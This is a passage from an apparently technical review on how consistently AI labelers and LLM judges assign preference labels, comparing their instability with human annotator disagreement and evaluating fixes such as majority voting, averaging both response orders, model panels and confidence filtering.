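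The pattern on coherence is probably misleading, because the smaller judges' noise hides part of the effect. The 8B model's results on both tasks in the table, and the 14B model's on coherence, fall below Bellibatlu and colleagues' 90% threshold for self-agreement. Raw agreement between two wordings rose with model size on all four tasks. This figure is more useful to a developer who makes one call per pair, because noise makes labels just as inconsistent as changes in wording do.

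Other comparisons also favour larger models. Llama 3.3 70B lost less to rewording than Llama 3.1 8B on all four tasks (1.5 points versus 5.8 on choices between responses), although the two models come from different releases. GPT-5.6-sol was the only one of Weng and colleagues' five judges with no measurable sensitivity to any rewrite that kept a policy's meaning. A developer worried about wording could therefore reasonably choose a larger model, though size alone doesn't guarantee a smaller effect.

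It is still unknown whether reasoning makes labelers more or less sensitive to wording. A labeler that works out what "shows more caution" and "is more careful" require might interpret both phrases the same way and give the same label. But a changed word could also lead to a different chain of reasoning that turns a small shift in probability into a confident label for the other response.

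## Comparisons with human raters: ambiguity or error

A labeler may give different verdicts on the same pair for two main reasons. The principle may leave the case open, so that either verdict is defensible, or the case may have an answer that the labeler sometimes misses. The road-trip pair looks open, because "shows more caution" doesn't settle whether a careful checklist beats a visit to the mechanic. If only one of two responses reveals the user's address, the address principle has a clear answer, so a labeler that changes its verdict is making mistakes.

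If ambiguity in a principle makes an AI labeler inconsistent, people should disagree about the pairs of responses it labels inconsistently, and different models should be inconsistent on the same pairs. If error causes the inconsistency, people should mostly agree on those pairs, and the inconsistent pairs should differ from model to model.

One way to find cases with an answer is to sort pairs of responses by what a list of principles implies, as Buyl and colleagues do. A pair has an answer if at least one principle favours a response and none opposes it, and they call a verdict for the other response arbitrary. Human labels were arbitrary in this sense on 28.9% of such pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. These rates probably overstate human error. The annotators hadn't worked from this list of 21 principles, and GPT-4o decided which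 response each principle favoured, so some "arbitrary" labels may reflect other values or GPT-4o's mistakes.

The evidence below comes from judges and human annotators. None of it comes from a labeler inside a training pipeline.

### Flips on clear and ambiguous cases

Weng and colleagues ran the most direct test. They reworded a safety policy and checked whether judges changed their verdicts on AI agents' actions. Each record in the safety part of the ASSEBench collection has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues called a record ambiguous if the two labels differed and clear if they matched, and sampled 150 of each. They called a changed verdict unreasonable if the record was clear and the rewrite kept the policy's meaning.

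Unreasonable flips made up 18% to 43% of all flips, depending on the judge. The researchers treat these figures as upper bounds because moving an exception to the front of a rule may change which obligation stands out. Without that rewrite, the range was 15.1% to 34.4%.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. Half of the sampled records were clear, and three of the five rewrites kept the policy's meaning, while two deliberately changed it slightly. If flips were equally likely for clear and unclear records and for all five rewrites, about 30% of them would count as unreasonable. Three of the five judges were at 29–31%. Excluding the exception rewrite lowers the chance figure to 25%, which accounts for much of the fall in the range.

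The excess flip rate, which subtracts the disagreement between identical reruns, is a better measure of the effect of wording.

| Judge | Share of flips that were unreasonable | Excess flips, all ASSEBench records | Excess flips, clear records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29% | 7.6% (all its records) | 6.5% |

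Rewording changed verdicts almost as often on clear records as on the whole sample. This is evidence against ambiguity as the main cause of the changes, at least for these judges and a fairly detailed policy. The sample also makes the problem look smaller than in practice, because only about 10% of ASSEBench records are ambiguous and most flips in a random sample would probably fall on clear ones.

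One of the paper's examples shows that reordering a policy can expose an error that rerunning the judge does not. An agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, yet the judge called its behaviour unsafe under the original policy and in all three reruns. The verdict changed to "safe" when the policy's exception, which was irrelevant to the case, moved to the front. If the paper describes the case accurately, the repeated "unsafe" verdict was wrong.

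However, "clear" here means only that a strict reader and a lenient reader gave the same label, so a record could count as clear even if several people reading Weng and colleagues' own policy would disagree about it.

The researchers also compared which records flipped for different judges. The Jaccard index, the number of records that flipped for both judges divided by the number that flipped for at least one, was below 0.20 for every pair of judges and below 0.05 for two pairs. They conclude that the fragility is specific to each model.

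A low index is weaker evidence of error than it seems, because flips are partly random. Suppose two judges waver on exactly the same records and each has a 30% chance of flipping on each one. Both judges would flip on about 9% of the records and at least one would flip on 51%, giving an index of 0.18. An index below 0.05 is harder to explain this way, since each judge's chance of flipping would have to be below 10%. The overlap results therefore favour error over shared ambiguity, though not decisively.

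Some results from other studies fit ambiguity better than error. In Smyth and colleagues' study of agents' reports, most of the judge's split verdicts were about the distinction that required the most interpretation. Vague one-line principles leave more room for interpretation than Weng and colleagues' policy did, and nobody has run a comparable test on such principles.

### How often people disagree with each other

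Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. People disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone's preference was slight or absent. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

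To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned each pair one or more causes. Response length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. An unclear request was a factor in 20% and 22%, and errors in a response, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, were a factor in 14% and 24%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from people's tastes and perspectives, not from careless annotation.

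Their own coding was only moderately consistent, with a kappa of about 0.6 when three of them coded the same examples. The annotators also judged overall preference or helpfulness instead of applying a written principle, so the figures describe how people respond to about the broadest possible standard. A narrower principle might rule out some of these causes. For example, "Choose the response that shows more caution" doesn't mention length, though length may still influence people.

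### How often people disagree with themselves

Disagreement between people could come from different standards or from noise in each person's choices. Researchers can separate these only by having the same people judge the same items again, and few preference datasets include such repeat judgments.

In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses to their own ChatGPT queries, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. These ten preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The second figure covers only 29 comparisons and is hardly distinguishable from chance.

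The 68% figure also implies a limit on how well any labeler can match human choices. If we ignore ties, it corresponds to an average human flip rate of between 20% and 32%, by the same conversion as for models. Even a labeler that knew which response each person usually preferred would then match a single recorded choice only 68–80% of the time. Ten people are too few to estimate these limits precisely, but they show why a labeler that disagrees with a human label isn't always wrong.

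Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar repeats in two existing datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the same annotator's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 comparisons. In PluriHarms, scores differed by that much in 35.7% of 673 comparisons, but four of the seven prompt pairs differed in meaning, so some of those gaps were justified. On the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 29.2% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. One annotator rated the harm of a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 under one wording and 0 under another.

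The researchers then sorted 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator had given the same exchange different scores. In 57% of them, the exchange contained nothing to have a view about. For example, one annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In another 32%, people could reasonably judge the response in several ways. One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only 9% looked like mistakes. The researchers relied on their own interpretation of each case, and 44 cases is a small sample.

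These categories carry over fairly well to labelers. The greeting resembles a pair on which a principle favours neither response, and the role-model answer resembles the road-trip pair. The label can reasonably vary in both cases, but only the second involves a choice between readings.

People aren't always this inconsistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports high stability when annotators rated the similarity of two responses again after a long delay, with the order reversed. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person and GPT-4o each labeled the topics of the same news articles twice. Krippendorff's alpha between the two rounds was about 0.80 for the person and 0.93 for GPT-4o. Both tasks were more clearly defined than choosing the better response.

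Models often repeat their own judgements more reliably than people do. Clifford and colleagues' models agreed with themselves 80.5% of the time on which response a principle favoured, compared with 68% for the ten people. But the tasks were different, and the people had three days to forget or reconsider. Greater consistency also doesn't show that a model has understood an open question better than a person has.

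### Three psychiatrists with different standards

People can also disagree because each consistently applies a different standard. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute joint practice session, they used eight five-point scales with detailed descriptions.

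The experts agreed poorly on every scale. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, so most of the variation in ratings didn't come from differences between responses. Agreement was lowest on how clearly a response set boundaries and admitted the limits of an AI. On that scale, expert A's average rating was 3.8 and expert C's was 2.1.

In interviews, the experts gave coherent reasons for their ratings. C gave high marks for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. B cared most about whether the response would lead someone to seek help, and argued that a safe but cold answer could make a person close the chat and not try again.

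Jafari and colleagues emphasise that expert C gave a 2 for boundaries in 96% of the cases where expert A gave a 4. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all the responses, so the 96% mostly reflects a fixed difference in strictness, not a close link between the two experts' ratings of particular responses.

That distinction matters for preference labels because A and C could still agree on which of two responses was better if they differed only in strictness. But the interviews suggest they would sometimes choose differently. Given a warm response that refers the user to a doctor and a cooler one that states it comes from an AI, C would probably prefer the second on boundaries, while A might see no difference. The study didn't test such choices.

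The experts rated each response only once, so the study can't measure the noise in each expert's ratings. But random noise alone wouldn't produce a 1.7-point gap between two averages over 360 responses. Asking C again would probably produce much the same ratings, and averaging all three experts would produce a standard that none of them holds. The experts also disagreed more about responses that might support suicidal thoughts than about those on ADHD, so a developer can't assume that experts will agree most where the stakes are highest.

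A labeler trained or prompted to imitate these experts might apply one expert's standard every time and look perfectly consistent, or it might switch between standards from call to call and look noisy. The principle would be equally unclear in both cases.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study how items with more than one reasonable rating distort the choice of an LLM judge. Developers usually collect several human ratings per item, combine them into one "gold" label, and pick the judge that matches the gold labels most often. This method assumes that each item has one right answer, so a judge can be marked wrong for choosing a reasonable rating that differs from the gold label.

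In a hypothetical example, a developer tests two labelers on 100 pairs of responses. The principle makes clear which response is better in 70 pairs and leaves the other 30 open, but the human raters had to pick a winner in every pair.

| Labeler | Matches on the 70 settled pairs | Matches on the 30 open pairs | Total matches | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 68 | 10 | 78 | 2 |
| Y | 60 | 27 | 87 | 10 |

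Labeler Y scores higher against the gold labels, although it makes five times as many real errors, because it happens to resolve the open pairs the same way the human raters do. The same problem could affect the "AI labeler alignment" score that Lee and colleagues used, since it counts every mismatch with a human choice as a failure.

To avoid it, the researchers let a rater mark every answer that seems reasonable, which they call a response set. They describe the gap between forced answers and response sets with one number,

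β = *P*(the positive answer is in the response set | the rater chose the negative answer when forced to pick one).

For fluency, β is the share of people who answer "not fluent" but would also accept "fluent". Guerdan and colleagues estimated β for the judges by asking each one ten times per item in both formats. On the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges often contradicted themselves on fluency, and some of that instability may have come from summaries for which two ratings were reasonable.

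Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, choosing a judge by its agreement with forced answers produced results up to 31% worse than choosing by response sets. The researchers tested the judges' verdicts in filtering out bad responses and in estimating how common a property is. In one example, a standard agreement measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent.

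The 31% is a worst case, and it depends partly on a simulation. The datasets don't record which other answers the human raters would have accepted, so the researchers tried a range of human β values based on their estimates for the judges. Their main point doesn't depend on the exact figure. If people and a judge resolve open cases differently, agreement with forced labels can't be used to tell whether the judge misunderstood the question.

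### Consistent verdicts on an open question

Unstable verdicts at least give a developer a reason to check the principle, but a labeler that always gives the same verdict on an open question provides no such signal. Suppose a labeler interprets "more caution" as "sends the user to an expert" and chooses the mechanic on every call, in both orders and under several rewordings. Its flip rate is zero, even though the principle doesn't favour the mechanic over the checklist.

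Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about people. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test, and so will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive." Repeating the question can't reveal that they are applying different standards. Models showed a similar pattern on He and colleagues' equality rule, where Qwen2.5 was consistent with itself but different models disagreed.

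Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that judges regularly pick a clear winner on pairs on which people disagree. This can penalise an assistant for reasonable behaviour, such as asking a clarifying question when a request is vague. Reward models have the same tendency. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, the widely used reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave its preferred response an average 76% chance of winning, compared with 84% on pairs where people agreed on a winner.

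Consistent scores can also be wrong, as Llama 3 8B's were in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. Developers therefore need to compare steady verdicts, as well as unstable ones, with an outside source. Other models are the cheapest source, but if they all tend to interpret the principle the same way, only human raters or a deliberately different wording will reveal that tendency.

### What to do with an unstable label

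A developer can try to remove the variation, keep it as information, or revise the principle.

Inconsistency is most worth removing when people agree on the answer. A flip on one of Weng and colleagues' clear records carries no information about whether the agent acted safely, and training on it only teaches the reward model a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend excluding or giving less weight to ratings that reflect no real preference, such as the scores for "Hello".

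But removing inconsistent judgments can change the overall answer as well as the amount of noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. PluriHarms doesn't test whether the filtered ratings train a better reward model. Discarding an AI labeler's unstable labels could similarly shift what the remaining labels favour, for example by leaving a larger share of pairs on which the labeler has a strong bias.

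Keeping the split makes most sense when people disagree for good reasons. If 60% of people prefer the checklist and 40% prefer the mechanic, a label that records only the checklist's win leaves out a real disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that training on majority labels teaches assistants to serve one group's perspective as though everyone shared it.

An ordinary soft label preserves only part of this information, because a label of 0.5 could mean that everyone finds the two responses equally good or that half the people strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. A standard reward model gives both responses the same score in either case. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. These models were better than standard ones at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, with an AUROC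 0.16 higher (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

However, their data recorded the views of several people, whereas an AI labeler's 60–40 split comes from one model and may not match the split among people. It could come from position bias, a stray word in the prompt or an inconclusive chain of reasoning. A developer would need to compare the labeler's probabilities with human votes on at least a sample of pairs before treating its uncertainty as a measure of human disagreement.

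Of the three options, only revising the principle can resolve an open case. Guerdan and colleagues recommend specifying the task fully wherever possible, including a clearly defined "tie" option for comparisons. In the psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries, for example, a rule that a response must state that it comes from an AI and not a professional would let all three experts, and probably most labelers, give the same verdict on that point.

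That rule would also adopt C's standard over A's, although Jafari and colleagues consider both clinically defensible. Whoever writes the more precise wording therefore decides a question of values for every user. A precise rule can also leave more pairs undecided, as Buyl and colleagues warn. Adding principles to cover those pairs creates more conflicts between principles. For some questions, a broad principle and a record of disagreement may be better than a precise rule that few people endorse.

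A developer could choose among the three with a fairly small study. Several people would apply the same principle to a few hundred pairs, including some that the labeler judges consistently and some that it doesn't, and would mark both responses if either choice seems reasonable. Some of them would judge the pairs again a few days later. If people agree with one another but not with the labeler, the labeler needs fixing. If they disagree but each repeats their own choice, they are reading the principle differently, and the developer has to revise it or accept the split. If they can't repeat their own choices either, the pair probably gives a reward model very little information about the principle.

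## Tests of voting, order averaging and panels of models

If people agree about a pair of responses but the labeler keeps changing its verdict, a developer can try to make its verdicts more consistent without editing the principle. The usual methods, which all require extra calls, are repeating the identical call and keeping the majority verdict, showing the pair in both orders and averaging the results, and polling several models.

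| Fix | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of repeated calls | Chance variation between calls | Position bias, effects of wording, the model's own reading of the principle |
| Averaging both orders | Position bias | Effects of wording, the model's own reading |
| Polling several models | Chance variation and the quirks of any one model | Errors and readings that the models share |

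Most of the evidence comes from judges. Only Lee and colleagues and a team at Tencent describe these fixes in a training pipeline.

### The majority-vote formula

Suppose a labeler gives its usual verdict with probability *p* on each call, independently of its other calls. If a developer makes an odd number of calls *K*, the probability that the majority matches the usual verdict is

*M* = Σ C(*K*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*K* − *j*), summed from *j* = (*K* + 1)/2 to *K*,

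where C(*K*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* calls out of *K*. With *p* = 0.9 and five calls, at least three must match, so *M* = 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590, or about 99%.

| *p* | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% |

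Voting works best on pairs that were already fairly stable. If a labeler gives its usual verdict on a pair 90% of the time, taking the majority of five votes cuts the chance that two labels disagree from 18% to under 2%. If it gives that verdict only 60% of the time, five votes cut the chance from 48% to 43%, and the labeler would need about 65 votes to reach its usual verdict 95% of the time. Vague principles tend to produce near-ties, so voting helps least on the pairs where labels are least consistent.

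Voting is also wasteful when a labeler answers immediately, because one greedy call returns the more likely verdict and the token probabilities give *p* directly. Voting is more useful when the provider hides the probabilities or the labeler reasons in writing first.

Voting can make position bias worse if every call shows the pair in the same order. The road-trip labeler picks the checklist 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. With a majority vote of 11 calls, the first figure rises to 92% and the second stays at 50%, so the order affects the label more than it does with one call.

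### How many votes

To estimate how many votes are needed, Yagubyan drew a few verdicts at random from the 50 that each judge gave on each of the 29 comparisons, then checked whether their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time.

| Questions | Votes needed to match 90% of the time | Votes needed to match 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
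| The 14 most stable | 1 | 3 |
| The 15 least stable | 15 | more than 50 |

The paper's abstract says that unstable questions need 15 votes to reach 95%, but its detailed results show that 15 votes reach only 90%. Even the 50-vote verdict is uncertain when the two responses are nearly tied. If a judge prefers one response 60% of the time, about one in ten batches of 50 votes will not give that response a majority.

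Yagubyan uses these figures to calculate a "noise budget", in which a benchmark of 100 questions has about 14 incorrect outcomes with one vote per question and about 5 with 11 votes. "Incorrect" is misleading, because the study compares the judge only with itself.

Judges that check concrete requirements need fewer votes. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, asked judges whether a research report, or the record of a coding agent's work, met a written requirement. Most of the gain in accuracy came within three to five votes, and the gain was larger for the coding records, which were much longer. But the researchers had removed about 6% of the original requirements because nobody could label them objectively, so the experiment excludes the criteria that most resemble vague principles. When Smyth and colleagues resampled their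 judge eight times, each of their main rates changed by less than one percentage point.

### When voting improves accuracy

Voting makes a labeler more accurate only on pairs that it usually gets right. If it picks the better response 70% of the time, five votes raise that to 84%, but if it does so only 30% of the time, they lower it to 16%.

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows how to predict the overall effect from just two calls per item, provided that the correct answers are known. Let *μ* be the share of single calls that are correct and *ν* the share of items on which both calls are correct. The accuracy of a three-vote majority must then lie between

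*ν* + 2(*μ* − *ν*)² / (1 − *μ*) and 3*ν* − 2*ν*² / *μ*.

The lower limit exceeds *μ* exactly when items with one correct call are more than twice as common as items with no correct calls. The table below compares two invented labelers with the same accuracy, each tested on 100 pairs. Its last column treats the observed shares as exact, although a sample this small would add some uncertainty.

| Labeler | Both calls right | One right | Both wrong | Accuracy with one call | Accuracy with three votes |
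|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 18 | 7 | 84% | 85–91% |
| B | 80 | 8 | 12 | 84% | 82–88% |

Three votes are certain to help labeler A, but they might make labeler B slightly worse because it repeats its mistakes more often. Liu tested the method on models that answered yes-or-no questions about pairs of texts, not on judges or labelers. The method identified settings in which voting added more than half a percentage point and others with little room for improvement. One model was less accurate than another on single calls but more accurate after voting.

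The gains from majority voting can be very small. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on decisions about legal documents. On 30 decisions, taking the majority of three identical calls changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points. One model had given the same answer all 12 times on every decision, so voting could not change its answers.

Liu's test requires correct labels, so it suits precise principles. When a principle is vague, the test may predict only agreement with whichever reading the annotators chose.

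### Averaging the two orders

In the road-trip example, the checklist's probability is 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, so the average is 0.6. If coming first raises a response's probability by as much as coming second lowers it, the two errors cancel exactly.

The cancellation is less exact if the bias acts on the log-odds, as in the earlier model of close pairs. Averaging the probabilities still picks the right winner, but it understates strong preferences. Suppose a labeler would choose a response 90% of the time without position bias, and a very strong bias adds 3 to the response's log-odds when it comes first and subtracts 3 when it comes second. The probabilities become 0.99 and 0.31, which average 0.65. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives the original 0.90.

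Both calls contain the same principle, so averaging them can't cancel a bias that comes from the wording. If "is more careful" raised the checklist's probability by 0.1 in both orders, the labeler would give 0.8 and 0.6, and the average would rise from 0.6 to 0.7. Averaging removes only the part of a wording effect that works by changing the position bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated the loss from rewording using one order of each pair, so their figures don't show how much of it would remain after averaging.

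Lee and colleagues stored the average of the two orders as a soft label. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a different version at Tencent. The labeler, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared the responses in writing and then scored each one. It judged every pair in both orders, and the response with the higher average score won. The reward model was trained only on which response won, so it could not distinguish narrow wins from clear ones.

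Averaging didn't make the Tencent labels accurate. Human checkers agreed with 78% of the labels on open questions, but with only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues found that the labeler tended to favour detailed, stylish answers even when they were wrong. Agreement rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple choice when the labeler checked final answers against a reference answer, which isn't available when labeling against vague principles.

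### Averaging several chains of reasoning

Lee and colleagues also tried averaging over chains of reasoning, which should reduce the chance that one unusual chain decides the label. For each pair of summaries, they had the labeler write 16 explanations in each order and averaged the resulting probabilities.

| Explanations per order | Temperature | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
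| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

They suggest that sampling at a higher temperature produces worse explanations than greedy decoding does. The experiment has no result for a single explanation at the higher temperatures, so it can't show whether averaging helped. Sixteen explanations scored within 0.4 points of four, so any benefit from averaging had probably levelled off by four. The experiment measured agreement with people rather than repeatability, so the averaged labels may still have been more repeatable than labels from one sampled explanation.

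### Keeping the average instead of the winner

A developer who calls a judge several times can store either the winning answer or the average. Wang and colleagues compared the two on benchmarks with human preferences, and the average of the judge's probabilities was more accurate than its most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table compares the RewardBench accuracies given earlier, which use the average over both orders, with the accuracies from the most likely answers.

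| Judge | Explained first? | Accuracy using the likeliest answer | Accuracy using the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | No | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 58.9% | 68.6% |

Averaging helps most when the two orders disagree. Suppose a judge gives a response a probability of 0.7 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. Counting only the judge's most likely answer in each order produces a tie, but the average is 0.575, so that response still wins. Strongly biased judges contradict themselves this way more often, which probably explains why Llama gained more than GPT-4o.

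Majority voting also changes what a reward model learns. The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so over many similar pairs, hard labels sampled with probability 0.6 give the same average gradient as a soft label of 0.6. If the labels for those pairs come from majority votes instead, training pushes the reward model towards a larger gap in scores as the number of votes grows.

| Label for a pair with *p* = 0.6 | Average label | Score gap it pulls towards |
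|---|---|---|
| Soft label, or one sampled vote | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Majority of 5 votes | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Majority of 11 votes | 0.75 | 1.12 |

Voting makes labels steadier partly by exaggerating weak preferences. This helps when one response is clearly better and the labeler usually picks it. But when the principle doesn't settle which response is better, voting trains the reward model on a strong preference where the labeler has only a slight one.

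A developer who can't read the probabilities can use the share of votes as a soft label, so three votes out of five become 0.6. This label is right on average but noisy, with a standard error of 0.22 for five votes and 0.15 for eleven when *p* is 0.6.

### Panels of models

Polling several models averages out chance variation, as repeating one model does, because each model's sampling is independent. It can also average out interpretations peculiar to one model. But most of the disagreement between Clifford and colleagues' models was chance variation within each model, so repeating one model would provide much of a panel's benefit.

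A panel can't remove errors that its members share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how common shared errors are among nine judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Kohli's result to justify grouping their judges by developer.

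If each judge's errors have variance *σ*² and any two judges' errors have correlation *φ*, the average of *k* judges has variance *σ*²[1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]/*k*. The same number of fully independent judges would have variance *σ*²/*k*. The panel is therefore worth

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

independent judges. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Five judges were already worth 1.96, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

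All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The nine judges' unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time.

Kohli then repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, which is closer to preference labeling. There, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time and the best single judge 95.5%, but a developer needs correct labels to identify that judge. On the sentence task, changing the prompt's wording or the temperature hardly changed the result, and asking for reasoning first made the judges' errors more alike. Choosing judges from different companies isn't enough to make them independent either, because each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from two companies.

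Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that the effective number of judges describes the variance of an average and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Their results on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, illustrate the difference.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of the majority |
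|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| 6 frontier models and 5 open-weight models | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The three strong models from different companies did slightly worse as a panel than their individual average. The panel that mixed strong and weak models was the most independent and had the best majority vote on these pairs. But on RewardBench the three strong models beat the mixed panel, 93.3% to 91.5%, even though they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, compared with 3.8 for the mixed panel.

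Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels. If three judges were each wrong 4% of the time, independently, and 4% of the labels were also wrong, each judge would score about 92%, as these three did on RewardBench. Their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, close to the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on the open-weight judges, which make many more errors of their own. Peng and colleagues adjudicated their labels carefully and found that three frontier judges shared only 16% to 21% of their errors, although their judges were also doing a different task.

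When a principle is vague, models may agree because they interpret it the same way rather than because they make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 items on which a specialised decision model had made a confident error. Three language-model judges repeated that error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One explanation the paper considers is that the written criterion points clearly to one answer, so every judge reaches it and misses a human label that departs from the text. A panel applying "choose the response that is less risky for humanity" could likewise be unanimous if all its members interpreted "risky" the same way, as He and colleagues' models seemed to do with a similar rule.

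### What the fixes cost

Lee and colleagues estimated the price of a label from GPT-4's 2023 rates. Each call used 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens and cost just under three cents. The table extends their estimate to other procedures and to the 182,831 pairs that Bai and colleagues labeled.

| Procedure | Calls per label | Calls for 182,831 pairs | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 0.18 million | $0.03 |
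| Both orders | 2 | 0.37 million | $0.06 |
| Five votes in one order | 5 | 0.91 million | $0.14 |
| Five votes, or five models, in both orders | 10 | 1.8 million | $0.29 |
| Sixteen explanations in both orders | 32 | 5.9 million | $0.91 |

A human label cost an estimated $0.67, so the procedure with sixteen explanations would have cost more than asking a person. Prices have changed since, but the procedure still needs the same number of calls. The cost of a panel also depends on which models are in it, and cost can vary even with a single model. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, three varied calls to one model cost $0.020 per decision, while three identical calls cost $0.009.

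Of the methods in the table, averaging the two orders gives the most benefit per extra call. One extra call removes most of the order bias, which repeating the same prompt can't reduce. If the labeler answers immediately, reading the probabilities in both orders also removes the sampling noise. Further calls are harder to justify. Yagubyan recommends screening every comparison with 5 to 10 runs and then giving the ambiguous ones 20 to 50. That suits a benchmark that has to produce a winner. In a training set, most of the calls would go to near-ties, which a developer could instead record as soft labels near one half or leave out.

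## Tests of filtering pairs by disagreement or confidence

A developer can reduce the influence of near-ties on training instead of spending more calls on them. The developer computes a confidence signal for every pair and sets a threshold, then drops the pairs below it, gives them less weight, or sends them to a person or a stronger model.

| Confidence signal | How the developer gets it | Errors it can miss |
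|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Repeat the same prompt and count votes for the winner | Anything the labeler does on every call, including position bias |
| Token probability | Read it from one call | The same |
| Agreement across orders | Swap the responses and compare the winners | Effects of wording, a fixed reading of the principle |
| Agreement across wordings | Reword the principle and compare the winners | Position bias if the order never changes, a fixed reading |
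| Agreement across models | Ask several models | Errors and readings that the models share |

Strict agreement rules can reject most of the data. For *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), a model that ranks shopping results, judges from three model families compared pairs of products in both orders. A verdict counted only if the judge picked the same product both times. All three families chose the same product on 1,843 pairs, while on 4,223 pairs only one family's verdict counted. The developers kept those 4,223 pairs as a separate, weaker tier.

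### Accuracy against coverage

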